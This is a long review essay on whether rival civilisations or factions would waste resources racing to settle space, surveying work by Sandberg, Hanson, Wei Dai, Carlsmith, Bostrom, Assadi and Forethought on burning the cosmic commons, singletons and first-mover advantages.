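When two groups from the same civilisation race from the same place, the richer one wins everything if each can see what the other is doing. Suppose A has 60 units of mass, B has 40, and each launches 10 units of probes at the same set of stars. A's probes have a Lorentz factor of 6 and travel at 0.986c, while B's have a Lorentz factor of 4 and travel at 0.968c. Over 1,000 light years, A's probes arrive about 19 years before B's. If the first to arrive keeps the site, A gets all the stars despite starting with only 60% of the resources.

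B could respond by launching half as many probes, each with twice the energy, which would reach half of the targets about six years before A's. But if A finds out in time, it can concentrate its resources in the same way, win those targets, and accept getting some of the others later. Sandberg concludes that secrecy and randomised strategies would be important, particularly for the weaker side. He also assumes that nobody can profitably take a site that someone else has claimed.

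Starting first is not always an advantage either. A ship that leaves d years late at speed v₂ still overtakes one that left at v₁ if the distance L is long enough:

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

A journey of 200 light years takes 400 years at 0.5c and 250 years at 0.8c, so a side could wait up to 150 years for the faster engine and still arrive no later. Over a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by a billionth of the speed of light. Rational rivals might therefore all stay at home until their technology stops improving, much as Hanson expected them to wait for growth to slow. The richer side would then win as before, which gives the weaker side a reason to launch early and quietly.

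The richer side can still lose if it carelessly heads straight for the target. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends its probes directly to a target 200 light years away, where they arrive after 240 years at 0.83c. The other group can reach only 0.55c, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. If it first settles nearby space and gathers resources there before launching, it arrives after 214 years. To win, it must spend at least 7 years gathering resources, but no more than 40.

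This example is more useful as a general lesson than as a forecast, because it spreads resources evenly through space. In reality, a ship that left the Sun at 0.55c would not have reached Proxima Centauri after seven years. Armstrong and Sandberg had earlier estimated that putting a new system's resources to use takes about 40 years, which would use up the whole margin. The advantage of gathering first is much more robust on journeys of millions of light years. The richer group could also gather first, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake.

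### How much would the racers burn?

Hanson's papers describe a race that burns the commons, but they do not estimate how much of it would be burned. Sandberg expects the fraction to be very small. A faster launch needs energy from a larger region, but the region's radius grows only as the cube root of the energy. A single solar system can supply probes with a Lorentz factor of 2, and probes with a factor of 100 million, which he treats as an extreme limit, would need a region only 464 times as wide. By his figures, the mass of one solar system could send more than five million kilograms of probes at 0.96c towards each star in the reachable universe. There are about 10²² of those stars, so using up one system would waste a negligible share of the total.

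He makes two exceptions. The first is when probes face a steady risk of destruction on the way, because the number needed for one arrival then grows exponentially with distance. Getting one probe through takes about 22,000 probes at ten times the distance that a typical probe survives, and about 5 × 10²¹ at fifty times that distance, so the expedition can consume almost any amount of resources. The second is when both sides have reached the maximum speed. Neither can then win by going faster, but each can launch more probes in the hope that one gets lucky, with no obvious point at which to stop.

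*Relativistic Colonization*, a post inspired by Armstrong and Sandberg's work, argues the opposite. It proposes probes that gather material and copy themselves while still moving, so that a swarm reaches every part of a galaxy at about the same time. Conventional probes have to land, build and send out a second generation, which takes tens of thousands of years in a galaxy the size of ours. The moving swarm could therefore set out thousands of years after conventional probes and still claim most of the stars.

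The swarm would use up a lot of matter to gather its fuel. Stars and gas are almost stationary, so the swarm has to accelerate whatever it picks up to its own speed, which it does by throwing other matter backwards. The faster it goes, the more it throws away and the less usable matter it leaves for anyone behind. The post concludes that a large part of everything in reach, perhaps most of it, would end up as rocket exhaust.

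Commenters doubted this, mainly because collecting matter at that speed would slow the probe down. They also questioned whether the extra speed was worth having. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about three and a half times as much kinetic energy and makes the probe 0.9% faster, so a detour that lengthens the route by 1% to reach fuel more than cancels the gain. The reply was that a probe could stop rarely and still average more than 0.9c, in which case probes would compete to make the fewest stops. This keeps a fast swarm plausible but weakens the argument for enormous waste, because a probe that rarely stops also rarely burns anything.

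The same disagreement came up on the LessWrong forum, in the comments on Wei Dai's short post *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that burning more resources wins a larger share of space, since a tiny fraction of them can send an absurd number of probes at nearly maximum speed, though he said he had not looked into it seriously. Dai first replied with a passage written by a language model, arguing that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches light speed. Another reader objected that each extra 9 in a speed such as 0.999 of light speed also brings less benefit than the last. Dai accepted that the passage was inconclusive and offered a simple model instead.

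In the model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of its half, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

If A burns slightly more, it loses that amount and gains b/(a + b)² times as much, where a and b are the amounts A and B burn. When both burn the same amount, the gain equals the loss at 0.25 of a galaxy each. Each player therefore burns half of what it owns and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. Each would have had a whole galaxy if they had shared the second one peacefully.

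The model assumes that a player who burns twice as much gets twice the odds, which Greenblatt doubted. More generally, if the odds vary with the amount burned raised to a power r, each player burns r/4 of a galaxy. If everyone is close to the maximum speed and burning more hardly improves the odds, r might be 0.04, and each player would burn only 1% of a galaxy.

The number of rounds is just as important. If the prize is a thousand galaxies and the odds are as Dai set them, both players would burn everything they had, but that is one galaxy out of 1,001. The waste becomes serious only if the thousand galaxies then fuel another round, and the winnings from that round fuel the next. Dai's reply describes how this could happen. If a probe can't fly directly to targets more than about ten times the usual distance between galaxies, every colony has new targets in range. If settlers can also convert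 a star into energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes, every colony has the means to race for those targets.

Without such a technology, the racers would have to leave most of the fuel behind. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. The fast settlers in Hanson's model stay for about 60 years, so even if they captured all the star's light during that time, they would use only about six billionths of its lifetime output. The phrase "burning the cosmic commons" therefore fits the race only if settlers travel in many short hops and can consume a whole star at each stop. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights make many hops unnecessary, at least at first, and nobody knows how to consume a whole star in such a short stay.

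### Saving energy for later

Sandberg finds that a race would waste little, but he warns that once settlers are too far apart to enforce an agreement, bad rules or early conflicts could push them into using their resources too soon. That might lose nearly all the value those resources could have had. He puts the possible loss at a factor of 10³⁰.

The factor comes from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), which assumes that almost anything an advanced civilisation values, from happy minds to knowledge, requires computation. A computer can do most operations reversibly, with no minimum energy use, but it must sometimes erase information, for instance to correct errors. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees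 above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and a joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible should therefore gather its resources, go dormant and wait.

A plan like this works only if there is little rivalry. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the civilisation has solved its internal coordination problems and can defend its territory. A settler who expected others to take its resources within the next trillion years would do better to use them all now.

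The aestivation hypothesis made the race Hanson described look even more wasteful, but in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* he objects that its proponents "get the physics of computation wrong". The full argument is in Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Charles Bennett is a pioneer of the physics of computation, so the objection deserves some weight.

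Erasing a bit moves disorder (entropy) out of the computer and into something else. The 10³⁰ figure assumes that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, so the energy needed to erase a bit depends on how cold that radiation is. But many other things in the universe can still absorb disorder. Heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can run an engine, which can pump disorder from the computer's memory into the cold object until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits the engine can erase depends only on how far the pair was from maximum disorder at the start, a quantity called negentropy. Each bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error, whether it is used today or in a trillion years.

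According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting becomes worthwhile only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to thermodynamic equilibrium. Even before then, the cooling sky gives it an extra reason to expand. Any inert matter can serve as the walls of a box that traps some of the background radiation. Once the sky is colder than the civilisation's used-up material, an engine running between that material and the trapped radiation can erase more bits, so even otherwise worthless matter becomes worth owning. The correction implies that a civilisation should grab more matter than under the original theory and skip the very long sleep that was meant to follow.

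Sandberg's warning still partly stands, because the correction applies only to a civilisation that works reversibly and controls its waste heat. Bennett and colleagues concede that a civilisation that carelessly dumps disorder into the open sky gives up part of a possible later bonus, and in their simplified model this bonus grows as the sky gets colder. Rocket exhaust scattered between the stars seems to be a good example of such dumping. But they are unsure whether the bonus would survive in a realistic model of the expanding universe, so the factor of 10³⁰ is best treated as a speculative upper limit on how much haste could waste. On either account, racers lose the negentropy they burn as fuel.

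### Races that somebody wants

If every racer regrets the waste, they have a common interest in stopping it. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this problem, a negative-sum race, from a worse one that people often confuse with it. In a negative-sum race, everyone does worse than they would under some available alternative. For example, two sides that both want to use galaxies for something would both rather not turn them into fuel. They would need to agree to stop, which may be hard, but neither side wants the race to continue.

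Good values might be at a disadvantage in competition even when nothing is wasted, which would be a worse problem. The usual reason to think otherwise is what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that actors with good aims can copy any strategy their rivals use and so have no inherent disadvantage. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competes with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both should gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they make at the end. Shulman's Eudaimonians are strategy-stealers in this sense.

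Locusts could break the assumption because they do not want resources for anything else. Suppose that settlers could burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip maker would find this absurd, and so would the utilitarian, but a locust would do it. Nor could anyone persuade it to stop by pointing out the waste, since burning things is what it likes. (It might still accept a border that gave it more to burn than it expected to win.)

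How much the locusts would gain depends on how much new territory physics allows them to win by burning a galaxy for speed. If they would win more than a galaxy's worth, Eudaimonians will burn galaxies too, and the locusts have no special advantage. They also have no advantage if the burning wins nothing. They gain one only when it wins some territory but less than a galaxy's worth, because then no one else would find it worthwhile. Close to light speed, each small increase in speed takes far more energy, which suggests that this middle range exists but that the locusts' lead within it would be small. A small lead could still be enough if arriving slightly earlier decides who owns a galaxy permanently.

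Carlsmith does not claim that this will happen, and says the outcome depends on physics, in which he is not an expert. He also worries that locusts, who love weapons, could force everyone else into an arms race if settlements are hard to defend. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value. The 20% figure follows from the 80% figure only if locusts win nearly everything whenever attackers have the advantage.

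He doesn't assume that a locust universe would be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outthink their rivals, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is more doubtful that they would feel love or show kindness to the weak. He tentatively concludes that the best futures require constraints on locust-like competitors, though he also finds the necessary control frightening.

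### Values that cannot wait

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which strategy stealing could fail:

- Good actors may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The winning strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
- Good actors may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans.
- Some actors may not care whether their descendants share their values, and so save the expense of preventing drift.
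- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Actors who reflect less may move faster, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

Most of these are losses that a settler has to accept during the race. Shulman's argument works for happy lives because the settlers can create them afterwards. But they can't put off honesty until the race is over, or undo cruelty they committed during it. If fast settlement required probes that suffered, Eudaimonians would have to choose between falling behind and causing some of what they most wanted to prevent. Commenters on Shulman's argument raised this case. The reply was that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so whatever they felt would matter much less than what the settlers later did with whole star systems.

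Dai's post describes a further disadvantage, which applies even when both sides care only about results. Either player A or player B wins, or both lose everything. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, because it would rather see B succeed than nobody. B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. A moves first and may press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, a fair coin decides the winner.

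B would press, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and the coin is worth only 1.5. A can work this out in advance, so passing is worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Nobody presses the button and nothing is lost, but B gets everything, even though A had the same button and the first turn. A can't copy B's threat because A cares too much about what would be destroyed.

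Greenblatt replied that if people solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, the contest will be nearly zero-sum for those who care mostly about long-run resources. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical catastrophe that would destroy everything and that an actor with few resources might be able to trigger. He also thought that negotiation should be fairly easy, because strongly locust-like values are unlikely. Dai answered that easy negotiation does not help the cautious side, since the players in his game do avoid the disaster but the altruist loses out.

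The main uncertainty in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* is how common such disadvantages are and how strongly they would shape the future. The post describes selection both within civilisations, where people who want to expand end up with more resources, and between them, where the more expansionist ones get more territory. Selection within a civilisation should be much stronger, because it involves many more competitors, unless the civilisation fixes its values before the race begins. The post calls the thesis trivially true but says the strength of the selection effect is unknown.

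In the comments, its author imagines an expansion led by "pure" grabbers and "safe" grabbers, of whom only the safe ones insist on expanding safely. If they form separate groups, the pure grabbers win the race. If the safe grabbers join the others in the hope of moderating them, they slow the project down, and their colleagues push them out or win them over, until nobody left presses hard for safety.

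Another commenter thought that both levels of selection were weak. The people now competing to control advanced AI seemed to him only somewhat grabbier than average, and he thought strong selection needs many different actors competing for a long time. Someone else pointed out that if engines are good enough, even slightly grabby civilisations will travel at almost the speed of light, the flat end of Sandberg's speed curve, where the greediest can hardly go any faster.

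The curve does not protect people who delay their departure. A civilisation that spent 1,000 years deciding what it valued, and then expanded at nearly the speed of light for a billion years, would lose a shell about 1,000 light years thick at the edge of its territory, or about a millionth of the distance it covers. But a faction that left the same planet at the start of those 1,000 years, at the same speed, would reach every star first.

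## Could one actor end the rivalry before anyone leaves the solar system?

Someone would have to stop a faction that wanted to leave, or persuade it to wait. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that if unchecked evolution would destroy what people value, only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could prevent it.

Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" describes two ways in which life could become steadily more intelligent and still lose everything worth having. In the first, people copy their minds into computers, then find it cheaper to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, for language and finally for running their own lives. Anyone who still does these things personally loses ground to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich, complex economy with no conscious being in it. In the second, the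 workers stay conscious, but those who do nothing except dull, repetitive work outcompete the rest, so love, jokes and games disappear.

Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to expect either outcome or to rule it out. He thinks past progress is less reassuring than it looks, since nobody would be around to notice on planets where evolution went badly. People's comfort today also depends on their having fewer children than they could support. Minds that can copy themselves might double in number every few days, faster than any economy could grow.

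He considers two remedies. Banning the ruthless types would come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. The other remedy is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourced minds and subsidising whole ones. A single country could do this at home, but it would grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose two blocs start out equal, and one accepts growth of 2% a year to protect its way of life while the other grows at 3%. After 500 years the second bloc is about 131 times as large, and the first has less than 1% of the total. The policy has ended selection within the first bloc, but selection between the blocs continues. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could maintain the policy indefinitely.

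However, a bloc can survive with a shrinking share. If property is secure, the gentler bloc keeps everything it had, and Bostrom's complaint is only that faster rivals claim the unowned resources of space before it can. His argument therefore relies on first-come ownership or insecure holdings. It is also weaker if the gentler bloc's values allow it to wait, as those of Shulman's Eudaimonians do.

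"Only a singleton" also allows for more arrangements than it may seem to. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a shared moral code that enforces itself. An alliance whose members stay in because each gains by it would count here as cooperation. Bostrom's argument requires that nobody can defect profitably, and having a single ruler is just one way to achieve that.

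### Changes that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might be good or bad, but a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied doesn't count.

Assadi's historical example is farming, which produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering. Farmers could therefore support larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably have refused the change if asked. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi points out that nobody chose it, because Stone Age people had no way to make such a decision together.

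This reading of the evidence is plausible but not established, and it doesn't show that unchosen changes turn out badly. Most people today are far richer and live far longer than nearly everyone before them. But those gains took thousands of years to arrive, and the foragers did not get their way of life back.

Competition looks weaker than this in modern life. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than coal, even though nuclear is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them some growth, yet no rival conquers them as a result. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, people can afford inefficient choices while wealth grows faster than population, but resource limits may eventually end that. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to win out before conditions change, but if it stops improving, the most competitive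 institutions could have time to prevail.

He identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a defensive advantage so large that a society could safely ignore its competitors.

The historical evidence about world government is mixed. Over the long run, people have tended to cooperate in larger groups, but no state has yet ruled the world. Even a world state that lasted a million years would exist for only a small part of the time Earth will remain habitable.

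Coordination without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots and moved along one spot a day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots and could see who was cheating. Technology might help larger rivals check on one another, or it might help them cheat. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons honestly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with a tiny amount of fissile material passed as a warhead.

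Assadi cites the Andaman Islanders as an example of defence by distance. It protected these foragers from farmers, without any treaty or government, until ocean navigation improved. Whether distance would also protect settlers at other stars is a separate question, which depends on weapons.

### Does competition decide everything if nothing stops it?

Assadi turns his three possible stops into a formula for anyone who thinks that an evolutionary future is inevitable without them:

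P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each of these failures a 50% chance should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. If the failures are equally likely, each must have less than about a 22% chance for that probability to fall below 1%. Very few people have good grounds for such confidence about the distant future, so there is fairly good reason not to dismiss the possibility.

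But the formula assumes more than continued competition. Without government, coordination or a safe refuge, competition continues almost by definition. For competition to decide what the future is like, selection also needs inherited differences and many generations, and it has to favour something that people would have rejected. If these further requirements have a 50% chance of being met, the 12.5% becomes 6.25%.

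The true figure could also be higher, because something capable of stopping the race might exist and still fail to stop it. A world government could collapse, or it could let the race continue because its leaders liked the result. If someone's estimates assume that humanity survives, Assadi also multiplies the figure by the probability that it does.

### Earth, the Sun and the stars

If a world government did emerge by conquest, it might do so at one of three stages, according to one model of the contest. An actor could first win control of Earth, probably with advanced AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone could win control of the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, the contest moves to other stars.

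The model's author guesses that about 70% of the long-term future will be determined in the first stage, about 30% in the second and almost none in the third. These weights are subjective, not calculated. They describe when the important things get settled, not the chance that a single actor wins.

The stars are given little weight partly because of a comparison between two ambitious rivals. One sends a ship to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, hoping to build a Dyson swarm there and expand from it. The other builds a swarm around the Sun. If the ship relies on lasers at home to speed it up and later slow it down, whoever dominates the solar system can interrupt the beam so that the ship flies past its target. If it relies on rockets, the journey could easily take a century, and by then the rival at home might have launched probes at thousands of stars.

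This is a good argument against leaving early with poor technology. It is much weaker if several powers share the Sun's energy when they learn to build fast ships, since none could then easily stop the others. The author agrees, and expects that nobody would gain control of the galaxy in that case.

The Sun matters so much because almost none of its energy reaches Earth. It gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, or slightly less than half a billionth. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. A swarm that captured 0.1% of the Sun's output would collect about 19 billion times as much power as humanity uses, or about two million times the sunlight that falls on Earth. The model gives 700 million times "more energy than Earth" for the same swarm, which fits neither comparison. If the comparison is with human energy use, the correction strengthens the argument, because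 the swarm's advantage over every economy on Earth would be even larger than the model's figure implies.

### What a head start is worth

McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas write in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners often assume first movers in space gain an advantage, without defining the term. For a Dyson swarm, launching first matters much less than being first to build an industry that can make more of itself. The swarm's collectors power mines and factories, which make more collectors, so capacity grows exponentially.

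If two actors grow equally fast and one starts earlier, the leader's capacity relative to the follower's is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

This ratio stays the same as long as both keep growing. If they grow until they have claimed all the Sun's energy, and neither takes anything from the other, the ratio also determines how they divide that energy.

| Lead | Doubling time | Leader's capacity compared with follower's | Leader's final share |
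|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 32 times | 97% |
| 4 months | 1 year | 1.26 times | 56% |
| 4 months | 7 months | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times | 94% |

A four-month lead could therefore matter very little or almost decide the rivalry, depending on how quickly self-replicating industry in space could double. Nobody knows what that doubling time would be.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury gives one indication of how much a head start could matter. In the three-stage model's account, the work takes 31 years, and 99% of the material is removed in the last four. The total removed therefore grows a hundredfold in four years, doubling about every seven months. A similar calculation from the same source finds that a rival who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up. If the leader had started with $500 million,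 the rival would need $40 billion. Several governments and companies could raise that much, but building and launching so much hardware at once might be harder.

A follower might also notice too late, because a swarm only ten doublings from completion is still just 0.1% of its final size. At seven months per doubling, those last ten take about six of the 31 years. The author thinks a builder could perhaps pass for an asteroid miner during the early years, because thin collectors seen edge-on would be almost invisible from Earth and the Sun would hide anything directly behind it. But the author gives concealment only about a 20% chance of working, and not for long.

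If both actors grow at the same rate, the follower still gets something, so the leader needs another advantage to get everything. For example, it could place its solar collectors closer to the Sun, where they would block the light reaching its rival's. The rival could then move closer still, until the collectors became too hot to work. This would favour whoever had the most heat-resistant design, and could turn a modest technical lead into control of most of the energy. But blocking a rival's light would be an obvious act of aggression, which is hard to describe as merely growing faster.

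### Why the gap might never open

Because a lead would be valuable, rivals have a reason to prevent one. One commenter on the three-stage model argued that if the technology for self-replicating industry in space exists, similar technology will exist on Earth, and everyone who has it will be racing to expand. The commenter compared waiting a year to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. On this view, a one-year lead would be decisive, so no capable rival would allow it.

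The author replied that a weaker power might overtake stronger ones by concentrating on space while they invested at home. This could happen if the stronger powers failed to see how valuable the Sun's energy was. But that would be a very large mistake, and it seems less likely the more widely people discuss Dyson swarms.

Another commenter objected that most of the necessary industry doesn't exist. Separate, poorly funded groups are working on parts of it, and they are about as close to an autonomous factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was to a modern battery plant. A programme larger than Apollo might close the gap sooner, but it would be hard to keep secret. The author's estimate of 20 to 60 years for a complete swarm comes mainly from an unpublished model, and the author describes the estimate as a subjective opinion.

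A colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could reach the mass of Mercury in about four years, ignoring problems such as waste heat. At that rate, even a short head start would become an enormous advantage. Growth this fast would also be possible on Earth, at least at first, so one actor might win the rivalry there before space mattered.

### Outgrowing everyone else on Earth

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The paper's argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work. An economy with AGI can use its output to make more machine workers, so growth may become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises. Most economists, however, don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

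Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at 3% a year keep the same relative size. In Forethought's simple model, a larger economy grows faster because of its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose A starts with 60% of world output and B with 40%, and k is such that A's output would become infinite after 30 years.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
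|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Physical limits would stop A's growth long before it became infinite, but A could have nearly everything by then. This could happen without B ever shrinking or A having to attack anyone.

If the United States has a quarter of world output and all other countries trade freely with one another, they form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. To win, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Forethought thinks AI could take a single country past that point, because Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. An eightfold rise from a quarter would be more than the whole world's output, but if the ratio of American output to everyone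 else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 73%, close to Forethought's estimate of 70%.

Such a bloc might not hold together. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them, and a single government could forbid its regions to break away.

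Forethought regards copying as the most serious objection. The leader has to make discoveries that followers can steal or imitate. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce when it announced o1 with a graph of how performance rose with computation. AI could also be most valuable where the factories are. If American AI systems teach German workers to build robots in German plants, the robots that build the next generation will be in Germany.

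To stop this, a government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies and accept slower growth. Forethought thinks a government might do so after a coup by a small group, or as part of an alliance against authoritarian rivals, but is unsure whether it would work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* was more confident, arguing that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employees will know the secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe or recruit. On that view, even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

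Whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world also depends heavily on the doubling time. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before rivals match its AI. If the machinery doubles every month, it is worth $512 trillion by the end, more than the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. If it doubles once a year, it is worth less than $1.7 trillion. Forethought expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, although it later added that rapid improvement in AI software beforehand could make faster doubling more plausible.

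### Making a lead permanent

A technological lead on Earth would probably fade once the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up, but claiming space could make the lead last. Suppose a country has 90% of the world economy for ten years and uses that time to claim 90% of the solar system. When rivals later match its technology, it still has 90% of the energy and materials. Forethought thinks that claiming space in proportion to existing wealth would make a lead permanent without making it larger. To turn a 60% share into 99%, a country would need some further advantage from going first, which Forethought considers plausible but doesn't demonstrate.

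One such advantage would be the power to keep everyone else from reaching space. A country that already had industry there might fill low orbits with debris so that rivals' rockets could not get through. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds this less worrying than it sounds, because rockets could carry tougher shielding. They have little armour today because collisions are so unlikely, and the added weight would be large but manageable. Inspecting payloads could also make it harder to launch the debris. Shooting rockets down might work better. Armed forces have probably already considered how to destroy nuclear missiles while their engines are still firing, and the same weapons could stop a rocket bound for orbit.

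The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to explore and use, according to *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. An actor that shut others out would therefore be breaking the law. But that freedom does not clearly stop one state or company from using so much sunlight that little is left for the others.

### Could the winner control settlers who had left?

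A single actor that controlled the solar system, or "singleton", would end the rivalry there, but it could lose control of any settlers it sent out once they were too far ahead to catch, as in Hanson's model. Bostrom proposes giving every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and ensuring that the settler's descendants share it. The checks would become stricter as technology improved, so the chance of defection in each new settlement would approach zero. The singleton could also delay expansion until it had this technology.

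Even if each settlement's chance of defecting approached zero, that would not be enough to rule out defections, because the number of settlements keeps growing. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, a billion settlements would produce about 1,000 defections. Even if the first settlement had a chance of 1, the second a half, the third a third and so on, the first billion would produce about 21. To keep the chance of even one defection below 1% across the 10²² or so stars in the reachable universe, the average chance of defecting would have to be below about 10⁻²⁴ per settlement.

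A few defections might do little harm if loyal neighbours surrounded them, but one at the leading edge would be much more dangerous. The singleton could tolerate more failures if it settled only the stars it could supervise, but then it would give up most of the universe. Bostrom calls the difficulty technical, which may be right for a civilisation able to build galaxy-crossing probes, though that civilisation would still have to solve it before the first departure.

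### What control could cost

A singleton reliable enough to control other star systems could also be impossible to remove. Bostrom warns that creating one might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a regime might last longer than past dictatorships because its leaders would have no outside world to show them that another way of life worked better, and no competitors to punish them for falling behind. They could even choose stagnation, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than one against only dangerous change.

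Carlsmith also worries about less deliberate failures. A government that suppressed rivals could also suppress experiments and criticism, leaving everyone with the same culture and the same mistakes. It would share the faults of guilds and monopolies, which often perform badly while keeping better competitors out. He compares a ruler who eliminates potential rivals early to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children after a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He adds that people who favour central control tend to imagine their preferred version of it and may get a much worse one.

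If a bad ruler's future would be worth nothing, control by a single ruler is better than unchecked competition only when the chance that the ruler would use its power well is greater than the share of the best possible value that competition would preserve. Someone who accepts the estimate that ignoring locusts would lose 20% of the future's value should therefore want more than an 80% chance of a good ruler. Someone who thinks competition would preserve only 10% would need just over a 10% chance. But if a bad ruler would create as much suffering as a good one would create happiness, that 10% threshold rises to 55%.

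These odds compare complete control with none, but a singleton might control much less. Bostrom describes one that leaves most people's lives alone and intervenes only against threats to its basic rules. A questioner suggested to Carlsmith that locusts could be banned and every other kind of value allowed. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values had to be kept from power, though he wanted to check the other ways good values can lose. Even a narrow ban would require someone to inspect every probe for hidden aims and stop any launch that failed. Whoever had that authority could also use it against settlers who weren't locusts.

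## Would settlements around different stars go to war?

If nobody controls the launches, the galaxy could fill with settlements that obey no common ruler. Torres, who writes about threats to human survival, argued in a 2018 paper that they would live in constant danger of destroying one another. In a summary for Nautilus, a science magazine, Torres concludes that settling space could make human extinction more likely. The argument has four premises:

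1. Settlements diverge in body and belief. Their people adapt to different worlds and, more importantly, redesign their own bodies and brains. They also develop separate languages, religions and politics. Some may doubt that the others are conscious, and feel no duty to spare them.
2. No common authority can reach them. A ship at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away, so the police would always come too late.
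3. Each fears the others' weapons. One settlement builds defences, its neighbour can't be sure that they are only defences, and both arm further.
4. Striking first becomes tempting. Threats of retaliation work only if the victim knows who attacked and can still hit back. With billions of possible attackers and very powerful weapons, neither is certain. Even a peaceful settlement might then destroy a neighbour that could become dangerous later.

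Torres credits the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) makes a similar case about the solar system. Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023) lists six dangers from the book: more violent wars, asteroids redirected as bombs, weaker restraints on dangerous technology, totalitarian rule, people who have become alien to one another, and unforeseen hazards.

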